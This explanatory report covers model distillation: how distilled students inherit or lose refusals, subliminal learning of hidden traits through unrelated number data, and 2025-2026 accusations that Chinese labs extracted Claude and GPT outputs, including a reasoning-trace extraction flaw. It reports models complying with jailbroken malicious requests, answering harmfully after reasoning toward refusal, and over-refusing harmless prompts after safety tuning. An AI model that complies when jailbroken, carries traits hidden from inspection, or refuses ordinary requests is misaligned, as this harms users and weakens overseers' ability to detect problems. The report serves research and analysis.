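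The students refused almost as often as the instruct models and on average gave fewer harmful replies. But a smaller share of their replies were rated responsible, 50.6% on average compared with 55.6% for the instruct models. The percentages are consistent with a test of 463 questions, so differences of one or two points for a single model mean little. The teacher, R1, did better than any of its students. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that it refused 67.6% of the questions on this test and gave no harmful replies.

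Zhang and colleagues treat the instruct models as the students' starting points and conclude that distillation harms safety. However, DeepSeek's release says that five of the six students, all except the Llama 70B, started from plain pre-trained models, which have had little or no refusal training. If that is right, most of those five students' refusals probably came from R1's replies, and the table compares R1's replies with Alibaba's and Meta's safety training instead of showing what distillation removed. That would be evidence that refusals pass to a student when the data includes them.

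*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) provides similar evidence. In DeepSeek's Llama 8B student, the decision to refuse some prompts depended on the first sentence of the reasoning trace. The paper found that these patterns carried over to the Qwen 7B student, which has a different base model but the same teacher.

The refusal questions in CHiSafetyBench cover only discrimination and a category labelled violations of values, so they don't test whether the students refuse requests about weapons or hacking. The students also did badly on the discrimination questions, refusing only 20% to 28% of them. In the benchmark's multiple-choice section, where a model has to recognise risky content, all six students scored lower on discrimination than the corresponding instruct models. The Qwen 7B student had the largest gap, at 25 points.

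Other tests also gave mixed results, which a single safety score would hide. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of a reasoning teacher with instruct models. On harmless prompts, toxicity was 20.28% for the students and 17.72% for the instruct models, and the rate of stereotyped replies was 10.50% compared with 4.91%. But the students leaked less private information. In one test designed to draw it out, their leak rate was 49.70%, compared with 96.53% for the instruct models.

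### Problems with learning from reasoning traces

A student trained on reasoning traces that end in refusals can learn something other than refusal. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained students on safe replies from R1, including the reasoning. The students still produced harmful replies. The researchers found five risky patterns in the traces, including failing to identify the request as harmful, being inconsistent about whether to help, mentioning harmful details in the reasoning, and concluding that the request should be refused but then giving a harmful answer.

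Fine-tuning counts every token, so a reply with 500 tokens of indecisive reasoning and a 20-token refusal trains the student mostly to produce indecisive reasoning. If the student later reasons similarly but reaches a different conclusion, it won't refuse. A copier who collects only final answers would avoid this problem but lose most of the benefit of the reasoning traces.

*DART* (2026) reports a related failure on questions about when it is right to treat demographic groups differently. The student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's output safe.

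Copiers can try to put safeguards back. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety training with reasoning. The refusal rate rose by 18.39 points and the harm rate fell by 1.45 points, with no notable loss of reasoning ability. But safety training may also make models refuse harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two safety-tuned versions of DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student. One refused 36.4% of harmless prompts and the other 41.2%, compared with 1.6% for the untuned student.

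Whether a copy has refusals depends a good deal on the copier's goals, since a company with a product to sell has reasons to add them and someone planning an attack does not. Anthropic's claim is therefore partly a prediction about the people doing the copying. Ordinary tests of distillation won't show whether the claim is right because, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out, they usually check whether the student has kept the teacher's skills and ignore its safety behaviour.

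### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments have tested models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that R1-0528 (an updated R1) responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania, in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded against R1. A model can evidently refuse many plainly worded requests and still comply when jailbroken.

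*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. But the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure capability, so the evaluation doesn't show whose safeguards are better.

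CAISI compared safeguards in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, a company that Anthropic's February post doesn't accuse of distillation. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the best public jailbreak they had. But it never refused during ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits as an agent and weren't framed as openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models.

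This comparison favours closed models in one respect. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' classifiers running, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights. Part of the gap may therefore come from the classifiers, which no student model could have copied. CAISI adds that users who host an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway.

None of these evaluations measures the effect of distillation. The companies pre-trained their own large models and made their own decisions about refusal training, and no version of Kimi K3 trained without the alleged copying exists for comparison. A weak safeguard in one of these models might result from distillation, the developer's priorities, or less work on safety.

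### Harmless replies and hazardous ability

Anthropic's other concern is capability. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless-looking outputs from a safeguarded model can make it better at hazardous tasks.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only eight tasks and used a language model as the main grader, which can report faults that don't exist or miss real ones. When they planted mistakes in replies to check the grader, it lowered the score for about half of them. The trained models remained less capable than frontier models, and training on replies from less closely related fields helped little. Safeguards still reduced the gain, which was about a third smaller than the gain from openly hazardous training data. The finding weakens the assumption that blocking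 every dangerous reply prevents dangerous copying, but it doesn't show that blocking is useless.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can absorb a teacher's traits from text that doesn't express them, which they called subliminal learning. A copy might therefore pick up the teacher's refusals from replies about code, or a bias that nobody could find in the data.

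*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. The researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. For example, it might continue 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tune a student on the remaining replies without showing it the owl instruction. If the student started from the same model as the teacher, it often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal and mentioning owls in answers to everyday questions.

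To find out what carried the preference, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers among the replies, which kept every number but destroyed the order. The effect in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, which suggested that the signal lay in the sequences and not in a set of "owl numbers". Where the signal lies may vary between models, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced all the numbers with random ones that occurred at matching frequencies. The replacements kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

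In the control most important to a copier, Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why.

### Why the starting weights matter

Suppose teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher then acquires a trait through a small change $\varepsilon\Delta$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs for an input $x$ respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about

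$$f_T(x) - f_S(x) \approx \varepsilon J(x)\Delta$$

The student takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference. Its weights change by

$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\varepsilon\, J(x)^\top J(x)\Delta$$

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the product of the two changes:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\varepsilon\, \lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

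A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless the trait has no effect on the outputs for $x$. The input $x$ can be a list of numbers and doesn't have to be about owls.

The theorem covers one small training step and gives the direction of the change but not its size. Real students take thousands of steps on sampled tokens, so the theorem shows that subliminal learning is possible without predicting how strong it will be.

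With a different base model, both parts of the argument fail. Most of the gap between the outputs now comes from ordinary differences between two unrelated models, and only a tiny part comes from the trait. The student also has its own version of $J$, so the same correction to its outputs changes different weights with different functions. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a preference for owls shifts the teacher's numbers in a particular way, and the student can pick up the preference only if its own network links owls to numbers in the same way.

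Experiments on activations support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction in its activations that has much the same effect as the teacher's instruction. When the researchers extracted such directions from two models, each direction was best at predicting text from the model it came from.

### How much passes between different models

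The effect is much weaker across base models, but it doesn't always vanish. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number sequences, varying what each student shared with its teacher. They counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student, and measured the gain in those runs over a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
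|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so the effect doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is usually much stronger with them. Exceptions include one pair with different starting weights and data order that gained 61.1 points. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general command of language. Most of the models had only 160 million parameters, and the traits were simple preferences.

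Even with a shared base, the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen's default system prompt to train a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the 8.9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, and none when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA.

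Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that LoRA causes the effect. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But fully trained students also acquired the preference when they had far more data. Feng and colleagues think any constraint that favours simple solutions, such as LoRA, strengthens the effect. Copiers often have a lot of data and sometimes use LoRA, so these conditions offer little reassurance when the student shares the teacher's base model.

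### What a copier with a different base can expect

An outsider who copies a closed commercial model normally has to start from a different model. The hidden channel is therefore probably weak, so a copier can't rely on it to pass the teacher's refusals to a student trained on replies about code, and a secret bias in the teacher is less likely to reach the copy through it.

Companies that distil their own models have more reason to worry about hidden traits. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer ordinary instructions. A fresh copy of the original Qwen model, trained only on those answers, got better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the original's 26.6% accuracy.

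Traits can still pass between different models through what the text says. In an experiment known as phantom transfer, a teacher model that favored something, such as the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. Software and an AI judge then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the favored subject, but students from other model families still acquired the preference. Follow-up work found that the remaining answers contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot. A copier with an unrelated base model could inherit a teacher's opinions and habits this way, because natural language can carry far more of these traces than lists of numbers can.

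Training on the teacher's probabilities may weaken the protection that comes from giving the student a different base model. When Tang and colleagues used these probabilities in on-policy training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of the signal in related tests came from the probabilities of the animal names themselves, which query access doesn't provide.

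## The accusations of copying frontier models, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and three American government agencies had accused a total of eight Chinese companies. The accusers have published many numbers but little of the evidence supporting them, and the Chinese government rejects the accusations.

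Each accusation combines claims that need different kinds of proof. A provider can see in its logs that certain accounts sent suspicious requests, but it has to infer who controlled those accounts, using payment details, network addresses and the requests themselves. The training takes place on the copier's computers, so the provider normally can't see whether anyone used the replies, or for which model.

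### OpenAI and DeepSeek

In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported at about the same time that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in late 2024. Neither company published its records.

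DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when an expanded version of its R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. In exchanges with the journal's reviewers, the researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They wrote that they had trained the base model on web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible, since people had been posting ChatGPT's replies online for years, including the ShareGPT conversations that LMSYS used for Vicuna. But DeepSeek hasn't released its training data, so outsiders can't check either the accusation or the denial.

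OpenAI became more specific in a memo to the House Select Committee on China, which TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* dates to 12 February 2026. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models" and obtain their outputs. API customers ordinarily write code to access models, so the charge depends on what the employees wanted the outputs for and whether they were allowed to have them.

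Just Security treats the memo as corroboration of Anthropic's disclosure later that month. The memo adds some support because the two companies keep separate logs. But both compete with DeepSeek, and readers cannot check either company's claims.

### Anthropic's first disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts active at once and mixed requests that collected training data with unrelated customers' requests.

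| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions | metadata that led to particular researchers; synchronised traffic and shared payment methods |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
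| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use | metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest of the three but had the widest range of uses. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues later tested a similar method with GPT-5.2-chat. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to suggest replies that Chinese censors would accept to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

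Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch alone is weak evidence of distillation, because ordinary developers also move to new models on release day. The match with MiniMax's product plans is stronger evidence, though Anthropic hasn't said how close the match was.

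Metadata that leads to named researchers would be good evidence that a company's staff used Claude, but it doesn't show why, since staff at AI companies also use Claude to write ordinary software. Anthropic relies on the pattern of requests to show that the purpose was distillation. It gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which is harmless by itself. The prompt became suspicious because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

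Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the post "to make the evidence available", but the post describes the evidence and includes no logs or account records. Anthropic also says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it doesn't name those companies. It has a policy interest too, since it supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them.

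### The White House memo and the Alibaba letter

The American government adopted the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) summarises the charge as using proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a passage in which Kratsios accuses "foreign entities, principally based in China".

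Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Reuters saw the letter, and Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* carries its report. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges, or about 640,000 a day, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind against the company. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

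According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic sent the letter before a Senate hearing on AI. In it, the company warned that distillation could help China reach the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. This was a prediction, since Anthropic has reported no attempts to distil Mythos Preview itself.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

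Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, on 16 July 2026 and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. Fable was Anthropic's most capable generally available model. In the post, which SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes, he didn't say what the information was or where it came from. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg of the State Department made similar claims, but these aren't additional evidence.

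OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems. Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot had about five weeks at most to collect its replies, train on them and release K3. eWeek mentions a restriction on Fable 5 from 12 June, which may have shortened this period. Five weeks is probably too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, but it leaves time for fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model on 1,000 traces in under half an hour. The accusation could therefore be true if it concerns the last stages of training.

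China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and describes it as the first direct Chinese government response to the accusations about K3.

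The second point is true, since American researchers also train on Chinese models' outputs. Guha and colleagues' mostly American OpenThoughts project, for example, trained its best student model on answers from Alibaba's QwQ. But Alibaba releases QwQ's weights under a permissive licence, so the researchers didn't need to hide who they were. Their work supports Beijing's argument that the technique is normal, though it doesn't address a complaint about false accounts.

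Chinese officials seem to have been less categorical in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and made no concrete commitments, but was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. That official is the only source for the Chinese position in Reuters' report, which appears in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

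### The joint advisory

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation so far. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

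The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. MiniMax allegedly used Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model, and allegedly tried to make Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, believe that it was a MiniMax product. StepFun allegedly used several Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agent skills of Step 4. But the entries on these companies include no account records, sample requests or explanation of how the agencies know this.

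The dates in the entry on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table compares those dates with the release dates of ten of the listed models.

| Model on the list | Released | Out before R1? | Out by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
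| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no | yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | no | no |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no | no |

Eight of these ten models came out too late to help train the original R1, and three of them came out after the period the agencies give. OpenAI didn't use the names in the other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". They probably refer to the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

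The agencies may have made these errors because they had later versions in mind. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and kept updating V3 for the rest of the year. But if the agencies meant those versions, the end date should be later than mid-2025. They also date R1 to early 2025 and don't mention any updates. The errors make the list poor evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1, though they don't show that it never distilled these models.

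The list for Moonshot also has oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows distillation, so Moonshot could have distilled it openly without asking permission. GPT-3 is on the list too, though a 2020 model would have been a strange choice of teacher for a campaign that began in mid-2025.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its V3 report, which the agencies cite for the figure, that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Anyone who took it as the full cost of developing the model was therefore mistaken, whether or not DeepSeek copied another model.

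It isn't clear how independent the advisory is of the companies. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic heavily championed the investigation. Intelligence agencies may well have their own sources, but some of the advisory's contents may come from the same company logs as the earlier accusations. Until the agencies say which parts do, the advisory can't fully confirm those accusations.

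China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September. The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, also called the accusations groundless and told Washington to stop, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

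### Anthropic's September report

On 10 September, Anthropic published its third disclosure in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accuses seven Chinese companies. Five of them also appear in the agencies' advisory: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai (which Anthropic calls Zhipu). The other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives the numbers from all three disclosures and the periods they cover.

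| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
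| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap in May and early June, so adding these numbers up could count many exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter are also among the 151 million, about 122 million were missing from the June count. Either the traffic rose sharply after 5 June or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

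The counts also don't measure how much training data anyone collected. If an exchange is one request and one reply, a coding agent can generate dozens of them on a single task. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and most of them were used to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba allegedly used Claude for research on model design as well as for distillation.

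Anthropic alleges that some of the traffic came from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, which secretly forwarded their requests to Claude and passed off its replies as those of their own models. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges, and extracted reasoning traces from them for training. The total of 23 million may therefore include requests that served a customer but were never used for training. If the allegation is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service in those ten days may have received replies from Claude instead.

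Moonshot's ten days of traffic averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, about what a real person might send. Alibaba's traffic averaged up to about 850 at its peak, so volume alone would have exposed Alibaba's accounts much sooner than Moonshot's.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns with "high confidence". Much of its evidence seems to come from the conversations themselves. Anthropic describes a user who thought he was asking Kimi to analyse surveillance footage, and an IT operator whose request to DeepSeek contained live login details for a Russian government database. Finding a request meant for Kimi in Claude's logs would be strong evidence that someone had forwarded it. SenseTime allegedly also used Claude to write its distillation software and to run and monitor the training, so Anthropic may have seen part of a process that is normally hidden from providers. But Anthropic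 hasn't released the conversations, which contain other people's private data, and no outside party has confirmed its reading of them.

Anthropic's claims about motives are weaker. Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and then extended it, and most of Xiaomi's traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have planned the trial to gather conversations for distillation. But free trials are also ordinary marketing, and the timing could also fit Xiaomi deciding afterwards to use the conversations it had.

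Anthropic gives no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a reseller of Claude and GPT models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax wanted to collect the reseller's customers' conversations. Neither method necessarily leaves a trace that distinguishes the copier from an ordinary customer, so the companies with the largest totals may be those whose copying Anthropic could count best.

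Anthropic's report does little to confirm what the White House and the agencies say about K3. According to Anthropic, only one of the cases it describes involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it reports is Zhipu's. Zhipu allegedly gave up because of Fable's cyber safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model. Anthropic says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. Its detailed account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't mention Fable, although Anthropic is the company best placed to see Moonshot copying that model. The report covers only a selection of cases, however, and the government may know of others.

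### OpenAI's campaign of July 2026

On 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It dated the first activity to the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests that fitted the campaign's pattern. OpenAI said it had completely stopped the campaign by 28 July.

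Two articles give different accounts of a further figure of 15,000 users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by 28 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* reports that OpenAI found 15,000 users when it investigated further. Only the first account implies that the campaign was still growing quickly when OpenAI ended it.

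The operators exploited a flaw, since fixed, in how OpenAI protected a model's reasoning when it passed between conversations. They didn't break the company's encryption or get into its databases. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts succeeded or which models they targeted. The 16,000 requests are far fewer than the millions Anthropic reported, but even a modest success rate could have produced more than the 1,000 traces that Muennighoff and colleagues needed for *s1*.

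OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. It doesn't say how large the cluster was, and it isn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson, of CyberScoop, notes that OpenAI gives no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

Other researchers have confirmed the weakness. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August 2026, reports recovering hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI acknowledged that the researchers' methods worked. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks.

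This confirms how such a campaign could work but not who ran it. Anthropic describes Moonshot and DeepSeek using a very similar technique on Claude, which makes OpenAI's attribution more believable. But the researchers found the flaw independently and tested it in early July, when OpenAI first noticed low-level activity. Others could have found it too, so the technique alone doesn't show that Moonshot was responsible.

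The campaign can't explain much about K3 either, because Moonshot had released the model eight days before the spike in requests. Only the low-volume activity of the first two weeks of July could have contributed, and the model was almost finished by then. Anything collected later could only have helped an update or a successor.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

The most useful evidence from outside the dispute came in November 2026, when Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to the report, carried in The Straits Times, distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Chinese companies had developed software to automate it and hired specialists to prepare the training material.

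Several of the examples are published papers that anyone can check. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on 10,750 bilingual examples. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever made the next advance.

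Alibaba researchers published a paper in April 2025 about using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, so that they could train a smaller model to organise such work. None of the three organisations responded to Reuters.

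These papers contradict the Ministry of Commerce's flat denial, at least as CSET summarises it. They show that Chinese developers, including a company that Anthropic accuses, have trained models on the outputs of American models. But the developers disclosed this openly, and about 5,000 answers from o1 is far fewer than 151 million exchanges through false accounts. Reuters' review establishes that the practice is common in China, but doesn't verify Anthropic's counts, OpenAI's attribution to Moonshot or the claim that K3 learned from Fable.

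The agencies also suspect that Beijing knew about the campaigns. In its review, Reuters found no government document that told companies to distil American models, but it did find general encouragement, including guidance on distillation in a manufacturing policy that eight Chinese government agencies issued in January 2026. This encouragement is consistent with a government wanting cheap, small models throughout its industry, and it doesn't show whether officials knew about covert collection from Claude or GPT.

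Reuters' sources disagreed about how much the copying matters to the quality of Chinese models (see the next section). One said that Chinese developers have recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output for training. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

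## How much of a copier's progress distillation explains

In November 2026 a US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, according to The Straits Times, and said distillation was one factor along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Several American researchers agree, including one who wants the US government to punish the copying.

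Part of the disagreement is about what "main reason" means. Suppose a company's old model scores 40 on a test and its new one scores 60. The new model would have scored 45 without the teacher's data, or 48 without large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation accounts for 15 of the 20 points gained and reinforcement learning for 12. These add up to more than 20 because each method works better with the other. An official could truthfully call distillation the main reason for the model's progress, and an engineer could also truthfully say that copying alone would have left it far behind.

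### How much data the campaigns could have produced

Anthropic's disclosures count exchanges, so any estimate of the amount of training data depends on how long an exchange is. An ordinary reply might have 2,000 tokens. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 in his February 2026 Interconnects post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* His range suits long agent sessions better than ordinary replies. The table applies both assumptions to three of Anthropic's counts, at an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens.

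| Anthropic's count | Exchanges | At 2,000 tokens each | At 10,000–25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.3 billion tokens, $6,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion tokens, $30,000–75,000 |
| All three companies, February | 16 million | 32 billion tokens, $640,000 | 160–400 billion tokens, $3.2–8 million |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 302 billion tokens, $6 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens, $30–75 million |

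These costs exclude input tokens. A coding agent usually resends its session so far with every request, so the real bill could be much larger. The token counts are upper limits on the training data at each assumed reply length, because Alibaba allegedly used some of its requests for research and nobody outside the companies knows how many replies they kept.

DeepSeek and Moonshot say in their technical reports that they pre-trained V3 and Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens each. The February total of 32 billion tokens is about 0.2% of that.

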